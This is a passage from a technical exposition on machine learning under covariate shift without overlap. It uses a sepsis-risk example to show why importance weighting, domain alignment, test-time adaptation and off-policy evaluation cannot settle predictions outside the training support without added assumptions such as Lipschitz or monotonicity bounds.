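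In the left-hand squares, the deployment density is 1/4 and the training density is 1/2, so every training point gets a weight of 1/2. Because the weights are equal, weighted training has the same best classifiers as ordinary training. The simplest boundary between the training points is a horizontal line that continues to the right. The training data are identical whether the pattern repeats or reverses on the right. With this boundary, the classifier labels every deployment point correctly if the pattern repeats, but only half of them if it reverses, which is no better than guessing.

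The score of 50 per cent depends on the classifier extending what it has learned in the simplest way. A different rule would only shift errors from one version to the other. If a classifier is right about every point on the left and about a share $a$ of the points on the right in one version, it is right about a share $1 - a$ of the points on the right in the other. Its accuracy over the two versions therefore averages 75 per cent whatever the rule.

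In the experiment, the weighting method also had four labelled deployment points, one from each square. With the reversed pattern, a classifier trained on those four points alone did better than the weighted one. The weighting method used them only to set the weights of the training points, so it never trained on the two labels from the right-hand squares. (A repaired method from the same paper adds such points to the training data.)

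The same thing happens with images. Fang and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits printed in red, then tested it on equal shares of red, green and blue digits. With importance weighting, it read 39.5 per cent of them correctly. A network that read every red digit correctly and guessed the others at random would score 40 per cent.

### When ten patients represent half the population

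Even when overlap holds, it can be too thin for reweighting to help much, as with the modified source in which one training patient in a thousand is over 60. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten such patients, each with a weight of about 500. Patients aged 40 to 60 get a weight of about 1, and younger patients get 0.

The effective sample size summarises how much information a weighted sample contains:

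$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

As the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains, it equals the number of examples when all weights are equal and drops toward 1 when a single weight dominates. In the example, the ten older patients add 10 × 500 = 5,000 to the sum of the weights and 10 × 500² = 2,500,000 to the sum of their squares. The patients aged 40 to 60, of whom there are about 5,000, add roughly 5,000 to each. This gives

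$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{(5{,}000 + 5{,}000)^2}{2{,}500{,}000 + 5{,}000} \approx 40.$$

So the 10,000 records are equivalent to about 40 unweighted records from deployment. Each mistake on one of the ten older patients raises the estimated error by 5 percentage points. The estimate is right on average, at 22.5 per cent, but its standard error is almost 8 points. An unweighted sample of 40 deployed patients would have a standard error of 6.6 points, so the formula is somewhat optimistic here. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) trace the formula's derivation in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* and conclude that it takes so many assumptions and approximations that the result can hardly be called a reasonable approximation. The formula is probably best used only as a rough warning.

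Reweighting is even less reliable with smaller samples. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (2023), a physics paper, gives the chance that a weighted estimate omits a thinly covered region. If each example has probability $q$ of coming from that region, the chance is $(1 - q)^N$ for $N$ examples. With 500 training patients and $q$ = 0.001, this is the 61 per cent chance, given earlier, of having nobody over 60. If the sample includes an older patient whom the model gets wrong, that one patient adds 100 percentage points to the estimated error. The estimate therefore averages 22.5 per cent across samples, but it is about 2.5 per cent in roughly four samples out of five and over 100 per cent in the rest.

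If the ten older patients are removed from the larger dataset, about half of the remaining patients have a weight of 1 and the others have 0, so the effective sample size rises from 40 to about 5,000. A developer who monitors this number would see a big improvement, even though the dataset has lost its last evidence about half of the deployed patients.

*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) shows the same effect in neural samplers, which are networks meant to generate points that follow a target distribution. The target had eight clusters. A sampler built to cover only one missed 87 per cent of the distribution, yet its effective sample size was at least 98 per cent of the maximum. Trained samplers that covered two clusters had effective sample sizes of 91 to 97 per cent of the maximum while missing 78 to 87 per cent of the distribution. Effective sample size stays high because the sampler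 closely fits the clusters it covers, which makes the weights nearly equal.

### Why software gives no warning

Software never gets to the division by zero past age 60, because it computes weights only for training patients.

The usual estimates of the ratio are also finite. A common method trains a second classifier to tell deployment inputs from training inputs, then converts its output into a weight:

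$$\hat{w}(x) = \frac{\hat{P}(\text{deployment} \mid x)}{\hat{P}(\text{training} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{n_{tr}}{n_{de}}.$$

The last factor corrects for the sizes of the two samples. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, uses this formula with held-out calibration data in place of the training data. It explicitly assumes that the calibration data sufficiently cover the test inputs, but the formula includes no check for this.

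With a perfect classifier, the weight of a 75-year-old would be infinite. A logistic regression, however, fits a smooth curve, and for the ages in the sepsis example it gives weights that rise from about 0.01 at age 20 to about 4 at age 60, with an effective sample size of about 3,400 out of 10,000. These numbers don't look alarming, but the reweighting in effect substitutes patients in their late fifties for the older ones, whether or not they resemble them.

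In *MANDOLINE*, Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022) consider the extreme case in which the two supports do not overlap. The true weights of all training examples are then zero, so the estimated error is zero and the model looks perfect. But weights from a regularised logistic regression, which penalises large coefficients, stay bounded, and Chen and colleagues remark that the normalised estimate can then still work well.

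In their setting, the variable that separates the two groups doesn't affect the model's errors. If it also has the same value for every training example, it multiplies all the weights by the same factor. Normalisation removes that factor, so the relevant variables determine the remaining weights. The remark gives no reason to trust finite weights when age separates the groups and also affects the errors.

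In one simulation, every deployment example carried an irrelevant mark that only a small fraction of the training examples shared. The classifier gave those few overlapping examples very large weights. When the fraction was small enough, the weights made the estimate less accurate than an unweighted estimate.

A classifier with many input variables can also separate the two samples by memorising them. Chen and colleagues added more and more irrelevant variables to another simulation until the weighted estimate was no better than the unweighted one. They warn that this could easily happen with medical images, which often have more pixels than the dataset has images. Near-perfect separation can therefore mean either that the supports differ or just that the classifier had too many variables to work with.

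### When the missing variable matters

Dockès and colleagues describe a hypothetical dataset for predicting heart failure that contains only men. If the dataset included some women, developers could balance the sexes by giving the women's records more weight, but it has no such records to reweight.

The developers could drop sex from the inputs. The ratio for the remaining variables might then be finite everywhere, so they could compute the weights. But if the same measurements imply a different risk in women, the relation between the remaining inputs and heart failure differs between training and deployment, so dropping sex turns a covariate shift into a concept shift. Dropping it is safe only if sex makes no difference to risk once the other variables are known, and the developers cannot check this with data from men alone.

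Chen and colleagues use a controlled version of this step, in which users name the properties of the data that have shifted and that matter for the task. The method then computes weights from those properties alone. It assumes that the training and deployment data overlap on the named properties, and its estimates are biased if users overlook an important property.

Researchers tested a method that computes weights only from properties that users name. They used it to estimate the accuracy of eight language models, which judge whether one sentence follows from another, on a more varied dataset than the one with labels. On the two-class version of the task, unweighted estimates were off by 3.0 percentage points on average. Three standard methods that computed weights from all the features did slightly worse, with average errors of 3.3 to 3.7 points. Using only the user-named properties reduced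 the average error to 1.6 points. This is only one pair of datasets, but it suggests that leaving out irrelevant variables can matter more than the choice of weighting algorithm.

### Clipped and relative weights

A few huge weights cause most of the instability, so developers often clip them, which means capping them at a maximum value. In the example with ten older patients, a cap of 50 raises the effective sample size from 40 to about 1,000 and reduces the standard error from almost 8 points to about 1.4. But the cap also introduces a large bias, because it cuts the ten patients' share of the total weight from 50 per cent to 9. As a result, the normalised estimate of the error falls from 22.5 per cent to about 8.

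With overlap, this trade-off can be worthwhile. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) cites a 2023 result that a standard regression method with truncated weights learns as fast as any method can in the worst case. Developers can raise the cap as they collect more data, which shrinks the bias. But in the original example, no training patient has a weight above 1, so a cap of 50 has no effect, and the bias stays the same however many patients the developers add.

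Relative weights change the denominator of the ratio instead:

$$w_\eta(x) = \frac{p_{de}(x)}{\eta\, p_{de}(x) + (1 - \eta)\, p_{tr}(x)}, \qquad 0 < \eta < 1.$$

Relative weights never exceed $1/\eta$, and they are defined past age 60, where they equal $1/\eta$. But the training data contain no patient over 60 to receive that weight. For the patients in the training data, the relative weights in the original example equal the ordinary ones, 0 below age 40 and 1 above it, whatever the value of $\eta$.

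Fang and colleagues compared the two kinds of weights on three image tasks where the deployment data included types of images missing from the training data.

| Task | What the training images contained | Accuracy with ordinary weights | Accuracy with relative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the digit odd or even? | Digits 0 to 3 only | 80.5% | 81.7% |
| Which digit is it? | Red digits only | 39.5% | 39.3% |
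| Which of 20 groups does the object belong to? | Two of the five classes in each group | 55.8% | 58.0% |

Relative weights helped a little on two tasks and not at all on the coloured digits. The "ordinary" weights also had a cap of 50, so the experiment is evidence about clipping too.

Another compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. The square root, for instance, turns a weight of 500 into about 22. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that developers usually select one exponent, by a statistical criterion or by weighted cross-validation, and so ignore the uncertainty about how much correction is best. Any such power leaves weights of 0 and 1 unchanged, so it has no effect in the original example.

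### Flexible models and neural networks

Even with overlap, weighting does not always improve a model. Dockès and colleagues predicted whether participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, were smokers. They trained on 90,000 people and tested on 9,000 with a different mix of ages. Weighting improved a linear model but made gradient boosting, a more flexible method, worse. A linear model cannot fit every age group well, so it helps to weight the fit towards the groups that are more common in the test data. Gradient boosting already fitted both young and old participants, so the weights only added variance.

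*Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* notes more generally that an unbiased estimate of the deployment risk usually requires weighting, but that finding the best predictor may not require it if the relation between input and label is stable and the model can represent that relation.

A flexible model lets the hospital skip reweighting only where the training data cover the deployed patients. Past age 60, models that fit the records about equally well can still disagree widely, as the decision tree, the Gaussian process and the neural network did.

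In neural networks, importance weights can lose their effect entirely. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) builds on two earlier findings. Byrd and Lipton observed this loss of effect in 2019 in networks trained without regularisation to fit all of their training data. Xu, Ye and Ruan later proved it for certain cases, including linear classifiers whose training classes can be separated by a straight boundary. Continued training moves such a boundary towards the position with the largest margin, which is the distance to the closest examples. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to listing it three times, which doesn't change any distance.

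Wang and colleagues blame the loss function. When the network's score favours the correct label by a large amount $z$, cross-entropy is close to $e^{-z}$. Multiplying it by a weight gives

$$w\, e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln w)},$$

so a weight of 500 has the same effect as lowering $z$ by 6.2. Training on separable data keeps pushing $z$ up without limit, and eventually a difference of 6.2 hardly matters. They propose a loss that falls off more slowly, for example like $1/z$. A weight of 500 is then equivalent to dividing $z$ by 500, which matters however large $z$ becomes.

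The proof covers linear classifiers when one class is much more common in training than in deployment. In that setting, the largest-margin classifier misclassifies at least an eighth of deployment cases, while the error with the new loss approaches zero as the data grow. The proof uses roughly the cube of the usual weight, which gives up the unbiased estimate that made reweighting appealing. In experiments on two image datasets, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points.

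The reply seems convincing when there is overlap, which Wang and colleagues assume. Regularisation can also restore the effect of the weights. With Wang and colleagues' loss, the weights would affect what the sepsis network learns, but all of its training patients are 60 or younger.

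## Why unlabelled inputs from the new region do not settle their labels

Reweighting uses the deployed patients' records only to compute weights. The hospital could try to learn more from these records, since it has thousands from patients over 60 and lacks only their labels. This is unsupervised domain adaptation, in which a learner receives labelled examples from one population and unlabelled inputs from another, and must predict labels in the second. A short proof shows that the unlabelled inputs cannot determine the labels outside the training support.

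### Two rules that fit the same data

Let $N$ be the part of the deployment support outside the training support (ages 60 to 80), and let $\pi$ be the share of deployed patients in $N$ (one half). Take any rule $g$ that labels every input 0 or 1, and let $g'$ be the rule that agrees with $g$ on the training support and gives the opposite label everywhere in $N$. Suppose one of these two rules gives the true labels.

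1. All training inputs lie where the rules agree, so the training labels are the same under both. The deployment inputs come without labels. The learner therefore receives the same data whichever rule is true, and it produces the same classifier $h$.
2. At every input in $N$, the rules give opposite labels, so $h$ is wrong under exactly one of them. Its error rates on $N$ under the two rules add up to 1.
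3. Under at least one rule, then, $h$ is wrong on at least half of $N$, and its error over all deployed patients is at least $\pi/2$.

For the hospital, this means an error of at least 25 per cent, even if the model is perfect up to age 60. If the learner makes random choices, the same bound holds for its average error. Fang and colleagues' four squares are an example of this argument.

Both rules satisfy covariate shift, because each applies unchanged to both populations. A million more unlabelled records would not help the hospital choose between them, because the records would be equally probable under $g$ and $g'$. The hospital could use the records to estimate precisely how many of its patients are over 60 and what their blood values look like, which would help it judge the size of the problem.

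If $g$ is roughly what clinicians expect, then $g'$ is absurd, because it reverses every patient's outlook on their sixtieth birthday. Ruling it out takes medical knowledge, which the records do not contain. Assumptions that express such knowledge can support a prediction, and a model that may abstain can avoid the error altogether. The proof covers a learner that has only the data and must make a prediction for every patient.

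Dong, Liu and Mao, in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, replace the worst case with an average over possible labelling rules. They start from a probability distribution over these rules, update it on both samples, and measure how uncertain the deployment labels still are. They prove that this remaining uncertainty, an entropy, sets a lower bound on any learner's risk. Suppose a clinician thinks $g$ is 99 times as likely as $g'$. A learner that follows $g$ then has an expected error of only 1 per cent past age 60, but this low error comes entirely from the clinician's odds, which the records leave unchanged.

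### The adaptation bound

Developers might still hope that a measured similarity between the populations guarantees something. The best-known guarantee of this kind comes from Ben-David et al. (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. For every classifier $h$ in a chosen class $H$,

$$R_{de}(h) \le R_{tr}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda,$$

where $R_{tr}$ and $R_{de}$ are the error rates in training and deployment, and

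$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H} = \sup_{h', h'' \in H} \big| P_{de}(h' \neq h'') - P_{tr}(h' \neq h'') \big|, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h^* \in H} \big[ R_{tr}(h^*) + R_{de}(h^*) \big].$$

The source error $R_{tr}(h)$ is the model's error in the training population, which developers can estimate from labelled data. The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ compares how often two classifiers from the class disagree in each population. Developers can estimate it from the two sets of inputs without labels. The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the best shared classifier, the member of the class that does best on both populations together.

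The derivation compares $h$ with that shared classifier $h^*$. In deployment, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree in deployment exceeds the rate in training by at most half the divergence. In training, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

The term $\lambda$ contains the deployment error of $h^*$, so estimating it requires deployment labels. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) notes that most of the published bounds it lists contain a similar term, and that quantifying this term usually requires at least some labelled data from the new population.

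Suppose the class contains all rules of the form "predict sepsis from age $t$ upwards". Two such rules disagree only on ages between their thresholds. The interval from 60 to 80 contains half of the deployed patients and no training patients, and no other interval has a larger difference between those two shares, so half the divergence is 1/2. Suppose also that no training patient had sepsis. Thresholds of 60 and 80 then both fit the training data perfectly. If everyone over 60 has sepsis, the threshold of 80 has a deployment error of 50 per cent, which is the maximum the bound permits (0 + 1/2 + 0). $\lambda$ is zero here because the class contains the true rule, but it would also be zero if nobody over 60 had sepsis, so even a hospital that knew $\lambda$ to be zero could not tell which threshold to use.

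### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The bound might be poor, and a better algorithm might do without some of its terms. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) settles this question for three common assumptions, taken in pairs.

| What the learner may assume | Enough to guarantee success? |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift and a good shared classifier (small $\lambda$) | No |
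| Covariate shift and a small divergence | No |
| A small divergence and a good shared classifier | Yes, by the bound |

Both negative results have the same form. For some input distributions, every learner, however much data it receives from them, has an error of at least 50 per cent with a probability of at least one half under some labelling rule that satisfies the two assumptions. The proofs use two rules that differ only outside the training support. The age thresholds of 60 and 80 are a simple example of the case in the first row.

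In the second row's example, all training patients were born on odd-numbered days and all deployed patients on even-numbered days, counting days consecutively, and the classifiers are thresholds on date of birth. Any interval of dates contains almost the same share of each population, so the divergence is tiny, yet no deployed patient shares a birth date with a training patient. Covariate shift only restricts labels at inputs that occur in both populations, so it allows even the implausible rule that all the training patients are healthy and all the deployed patients are septic. Ben-David and colleagues add that when there are far more possible inputs than records, the same input will rarely appear in both samples, so almost any labels are consistent with covariate shift. They conclude that the assumption is in a sense irrelevant in this setting, since it cannot replace either of the other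 two assumptions and is redundant when both hold.

They also construct two tasks in which the training data and the unlabelled inputs are the same but reweighting has opposite effects. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Deployment inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifiers predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, so every deployment input is classified as 0. Reweighting moves the threshold to 1, so they are all classified as 1. If the deployment labels are 1, reweighting cuts the error from 100 per cent to zero, and if they are 0, it raises the error from zero to 100 per cent. The task where reweighting fails involves a concept shift, because training inputs above 0.9 have label 1, and this shift cannot be detected from the unlabelled inputs.

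Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the problem can be hard even with overlap. They make very generous assumptions. Covariate shift holds, every input is at least half as likely in training as in deployment, and the learner knows that all deployed patients have the same label. A single labelled patient from deployment would settle the matter. Without one, no algorithm can keep its error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$ if the two samples together contain fewer than

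$$\sqrt{\big(1 - 2(\varepsilon + \delta)\big)\,|X|}$$

records, where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5 per cent, 30 yes-or-no variables require about 29,000 records, and 100 such variables require about $10^{15}$.

A simple construction shows where the square root comes from. Half of the possible inputs have label 1 and half have label 0, in no recognisable pattern. Training inputs are spread over both halves, and deployment inputs over only one. To find out which one, the learner needs an unlabelled deployment input that also occurs in the labelled data. As with shared birthdays in a group, a match becomes likely once the samples reach roughly the square root of the number of possible inputs. Redko and colleagues report a second version of the theorem in which labels can change only gradually from one input to the next, but the number of records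 needed still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

The same work shows that, in some settings, unlabelled deployment inputs can make up most of the large sample, and no more labelled examples are needed than in ordinary learning. Ben-David (2012), in the lecture *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, describes another case where unlabelled inputs help. If the final model has to be simple, such as a single straight boundary, it will be wrong somewhere, and unlabelled inputs show where errors would affect the most patients in deployment. Both benefits depend on labelled examples at or near the deployment inputs, and the hospital has none for a 75-year-old.

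### Making two populations look alike

Domain-invariant representations are a popular attempt to get round missing overlap. The deployment inputs may differ from the training inputs in their raw form, but perhaps a network can compute features in which the two populations look the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues gave an early theoretical account of this idea in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. In a common version, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), developers train three parts together:

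1. An encoder $\phi$ turns each input $x$ into features $z = \phi(x)$.
2. A classifier $f$ predicts the label from $z$ and learns from the labelled training examples.
3. A discriminator learns to tell from $z$ whether an input came from training or deployment, and the encoder learns to make it fail.

Such methods minimise

$$R_{tr}(f \circ \phi) + \alpha \, d\big(p_{tr}(z),\, p_{de}(z)\big),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the two distributions of features and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. These are the first two terms of the adaptation bound, computed on features instead of raw inputs. $\lambda$ is missing because it requires deployment labels. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, point out that $\lambda$ depends on the encoder, so training can increase it while reducing the other two.

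Their example also has four squares. The training points fill the upper left and lower right squares, and the deployment points fill the other two. The label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. The encoder may keep only one coordinate, measured from the centre.

| Coordinate kept | Rule that fits the training data | Distance between populations | Training error | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
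| Vertical | Label 1 if positive | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal | Label 1 if negative | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Each coordinate is spread evenly over the same range in both populations, so the discriminator can do no better than chance. The training objective is zero for both encoders, and nothing in the available data distinguishes the two solutions. But the encoder that uses the horizontal coordinate places the upper right square on top of the lower right one, and the classifier gives every deployment point the wrong label.

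The failure requires an encoder that discards information. If $\phi$ is invertible, so that one can recover $x$ from $z$, covariate shift in the inputs carries over to the features. But an invertible encoder also keeps whatever separates the populations, so it cannot create overlap where there was none. Johansson and colleagues express this trade-off in a bound with three terms. The first is a reweighted training loss, computed where the training data are dense enough. The second is the maximum possible loss multiplied by the excess share of deployment inputs in regions where the training data are too thin. The third is the extra loss due to information the encoder discarded. This term is zero for an invertible encoder and unobservable otherwise.

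When the earlier sepsis model includes age as a feature, the reweighted loss is 2.5 per cent and the missing support adds 50 points. The bound is therefore 52.5 per cent, while the true error is 22.5 per cent, because the bound in effect counts every prediction past age 60 as a possible error. If the encoder drops age and the remaining features overlap, the 50 points disappear from the observable part of the bound, and the hospital's uncertainty about older patients moves to the unobservable term.

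### Different class proportions

Alignment also causes errors when the classes occur in different proportions in the two populations. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them predicts sepsis for the same share of patients in each. If 2.5 per cent of training patients and 12 per cent of patients in deployment have sepsis, a model that predicts it for 2.5 per cent of each group must be wrong about at least 9.5 per cent of patients in deployment. Predicting sepsis more often lowers this minimum but raises the minimum for training patients by the same amount, so the two error rates always add up to at least 9.5 per cent. Perfect alignment therefore guarantees errors if sepsis is more common among older patients, as one would expect.

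Johansson and colleagues tested this with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They kept all ten digits in the labelled training data and removed more and more digits from the deployment data. The training data still covered every digit in deployment, so ordinary training should have sufficed. DANN nevertheless became steadily worse as the class proportions diverged. When zeros, ones and twos are missing from the deployment data, for instance, the discriminator can identify training images by these digits unless the encoder makes them resemble other digits.

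To find the source of the errors, the researchers froze DANN's encoder and refitted only the final classifier with deployment labels. Its accuracy came close to that of a network trained entirely on labelled deployment data. The features therefore still contained most of the information needed to tell the digits apart, and the errors came largely from a classifier that did not fit the deployment classes. Developers can refit the classifier quite easily if they have labels, but alignment is meant for cases where they have none.

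### When alignment works

The case for alignment is that it often improves accuracy on benchmarks, including some with no overlap at all. The standard example is MNIST-M, which overlays handwritten digits on random colour photographs. Such images have zero probability under the original MNIST, whose digits have plain backgrounds, so every one of them is an out-of-support input. Johansson and colleagues quote earlier results for networks tested on MNIST-M:

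| What the network trained on | Accuracy on MNIST-M |
|---|---|
| Labelled MNIST only | over 55% |
| Labelled MNIST and unlabelled MNIST-M | over 80% |
| Labelled MNIST-M | over 95% |

Unlabelled images thus closed roughly 60 per cent of the gap. This is compatible with the proof, because the classes correspond across the two datasets. A seven on a photograph of leaves has the same shape as a seven on a plain background, and the shape determines the label. If features keep the shape and discard the background, they overlap across the two datasets and still predict the label. Johansson and colleagues take the results as evidence that such features exist for this task. Their four squares show that training can miss good features even when they exist, since the vertical coordinate was available there too. On MNIST-M, something about the network or its training apparently leads it to learn features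 that match sevens with sevens.

In their experiment on MNIST-M, DANN beat ordinary training when the class proportions differed slightly between the training and deployment data, but it lost this advantage as more digit classes were removed from the deployment data.

Ben-David's lecture describes an older example from language processing, a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The program represents each word by its correlations with frequent words, such as determiners and prepositions, which occur in every kind of text. An unfamiliar technical noun then resembles familiar nouns because it also follows "the". Grammar gives a reason to expect that words with similar neighbours play similar roles. The hospital would need a comparable reason to treat a 75-year-old like a 50-year-old with the same blood values, and age may well change what those values mean. The benchmark gains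 don't provide such a reason, and researchers could measure them only because they had labels for the test images.

### Updating the model during deployment

Alignment needs the deployment inputs while the model is being trained. Test-time adaptation instead updates a finished model on each batch of unlabelled inputs as it arrives. An influential early method, *Tent* (2021), changes only the network's normalisation layers. It recomputes the averages and spreads of internal signals from the current batch, then adjusts each signal's scale and offset to reduce the entropy of the predictions. For two classes, this entropy is

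$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1 - p)\ln(1 - p),$$

which is largest at $p$ = 50 per cent and zero when the model is certain.

Recomputing the averages can correct a distortion that affects all inputs alike. Suppose a new laboratory analyser reads every patient's lactate, a warning sign for sepsis, one unit too high. Subtracting the new batch's average removes the error exactly, without any labels. But if lactate is one unit higher because the new patients are sicker, the same subtraction removes the warning. The unlabelled values can be identical in the two cases. Much of the research on test-time adaptation uses photographs with added noise, blur or artificial fog. These distortions resemble the analyser's error because the objects in the photographs have not changed, so removing them is correct.

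The entropy step strengthens whatever the model already predicts. If $z$ is the log-odds of sepsis, then

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p\,(1 - p),$$

so reducing the entropy lowers $z$ when it is negative and raises it when it is positive. This can help when most predictions in the batch are right. Inputs that belong together tend to share features, so updates from the clear cases can carry doubtful ones to the correct side.

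When most predictions are wrong, the same process reinforces the errors. The ReLU network from earlier gave a 75-year-old a 22 per cent risk, a log-odds of −1.24, and its log-odds were negative for every patient up to age 90. If the update can shift all the log-odds by a common amount, it reduces the entropy by lowering every patient's predicted risk. The next batch starts from this lower level, so repeated updates drive the predicted risk for all older patients towards zero, even if many of them have sepsis.

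The update uses no labels, so it produces the same model whether the true rule is $g$ or $g'$. The model's entropy falls, but the uncertainty that Dong and colleagues measure does not change. A hospital that judged the updated model by its average confidence would see an improvement under either rule.

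## Assumptions that permit predictions beyond the data

Opposite rules for patients over 60 fit the hospital's records equally well, so any prediction for a 75-year-old needs an assumption about how her risk relates to that of younger patients. Weak assumptions give a range of possible risks, and stronger ones can narrow the range to a single number.

### The range of possible outcomes

The weakest assumption is that a risk lies between 0 and 100 per cent, which is always true. It gave the earlier range of 2 to 52 per cent for the average risk over all deployed patients. Reporting every value that fits both the data and the stated assumptions is called partial identification. With only this weakest assumption, the limits of the range are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski.

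Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, apply similar worst-case reasoning to a model's errors. PAC-Bayes theory concerns a weighted collection of classifiers instead of a single one. Suppose the hospital draws a classifier at random for each patient, using weights $\rho$. One form of their bound on its deployment error is

$$R_{de}(\rho) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{de}(\rho) + \beta_\infty\, e_{tr}(\rho) + \eta.$$

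Here $d_{de}$ is how often two randomly drawn classifiers disagree on deployment patients, which the hospital can measure without labels. The term $e_{tr}$ is how often both are wrong on a training patient, and $\beta_\infty$ is the largest density ratio inside the training support. The last term, $\eta$, is the share of deployment patients outside the training support, multiplied by the highest error rate of any classifier in the collection on those patients.

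In the sepsis example, $\beta_\infty$ is 1 and half of the deployed patients are outside the support. If two classifiers disagree on 10 per cent of deployed patients and are both wrong on 3 per cent of training patients, the first two terms add up to 8 per cent. For linear classifiers, the collection contains the opposite of every member. The error rates of a classifier and its opposite add up to 100 per cent, so the worst member is wrong on at least half of the patients over 60. $\eta$ is therefore between 25 and 50 points. The lower figure equals the unavoidable worst-case error from the proof with two opposite rules.

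Changing the weights $\rho$ does not affect $\eta$, so Germain and colleagues leave it out of their learning algorithm and assume that it is small. Leaving it out doesn't change which weights minimise the bound, but the 8 per cent that remains in the hospital's case would not be a valid bound.

### Limits on how fast the risk changes

Suppose that the risk at age 60 is 8 per cent and that it changes by at most 0.5 percentage points a year. The risk at 70 then lies between 3 and 13 per cent. In general, a function $\mu$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its values at two inputs never differ by more than $L$ times the distance $d$ between them. Every training input $x_j$ then limits the value at a new input $x$:

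$$\max_j \big[\mu(x_j) - L\, d(x, x_j)\big] \;\le\; \mu(x) \;\le\; \min_j \big[\mu(x_j) + L\, d(x, x_j)\big].$$

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) prove in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* that no method can get narrower limits from this assumption alone, even with unlimited data from inside the support. More records only improve the estimate of $\mu$ inside the support, and they improve it slowly when there are many variables. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the mean squared error of the estimated limits shrinks like $n^{-2/(k+2)}$ for $n$ records and $k$ variables, so halving it takes about 2.8 times as many records with one variable and 32 times as many with eight.

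Training data can show that $L$ is too low, but they cannot show that it is high enough. In the hospital's records, the risk rises from 5 per cent at age 55 to 8 per cent at age 60, or 0.6 points a year, so the limit of 0.5 is too low. Even a limit of 0.6 could be too low, because the risk may rise faster after 60.

Small samples can also fail to reveal that a limit is too low. Khan and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from a yeast dataset and checked whether a model fitted to each sample stayed within a given limit. Almost every sample of up to 5,000 records was compatible with $L = 2$, but only 11 per cent of samples of 10,000 were.

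A second assumption is monotonicity, here that the risk never falls with age. Khan and colleagues suggest it for medical risk scores. On its own, it gives a risk of at least 8 per cent past age 60 and no useful upper limit. Combined with smoothness, it narrows the range considerably:

| Assumption about patients over 60 | Their average risk | Average risk of all deployed patients |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 100 per cent | 0 to 100% | 2 to 52% |
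| Changes by at most 0.6 points a year | 2.7 to 14% | 3.3 to 9% |
| The same, and never falls with age | 8 to 14% | 6 to 9% |

In the last row, the risk at age 75 can be from 8 to 17 per cent. This range excludes the default predictions of the tree (6.5 per cent), the Gaussian process (2.5 per cent) and the neural network (22 per cent).

Khan and colleagues recommend starting from the decision and asking how smooth the function would have to be to support it, rather than committing to one value of $L$. If the hospital can accept an average risk of up to 15 per cent among its older patients, it needs $L$ to be at most 0.7. Clinicians would then have to judge whether the risk could rise by more than 0.7 points a year after 60, given that the rise already on record is 0.6 points a year.

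The assumption also depends on how one measures distance. With very many variables, most patients are far apart, so the limits are loose. Between categories such as blood groups, there may be no distance over which the risk changes gradually. A smooth curve is the wrong description if something changes abruptly at a particular age, as when patients move into a care home.

### Decisions that the old rule never made

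Missing overlap also arises in off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under an old decision rule to estimate how a new one would perform. If a hospital never gave a certain antibiotic to patients with mild symptoms, its records contain no outcomes for evaluating a rule that would give it to them.

The usual method, a form of importance weighting, multiplies each recorded outcome by the probability of the decision under the new rule, divided by its probability under the old one. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that this in effect gives every untried decision a reward of zero. The method therefore avoids untried decisions when rewards run from 0 to 1, because zero is the worst possible result, but favours them when the same rewards are shifted to run from −1 to 0, because zero is then the best.

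Suppose a good rule has a true average reward of −0.1 and a bad one has −0.7. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the bad rule's decisions are untried and would each earn −1. These decisions contribute −0.6 to its true average, but weighting counts them as zero, so its estimated reward is −0.1. The two rules look equally good, and even unlimited data would not separate them.

The average weight equals 1 minus the share of untried decisions, just as the density ratio in the sepsis example averaged 1/2 when half of the deployed patients were missing. The hospital can therefore estimate that share by subtracting the average weight in its log from 1, if it recorded the probability of each decision at the time.

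Sachdeva and colleagues compared three remedies on image data and credit-card data. Forbidding untried decisions did poorly, probably because it often excluded the best one. Predicting the missing rewards with a regression model did well when the model was good, but the results got worse as the model was given fewer input features. Limiting how often a rule may make untried decisions did well on both datasets and needs no regression model. They recommend this third remedy for practical use, although it still permits some decisions with unknown results.

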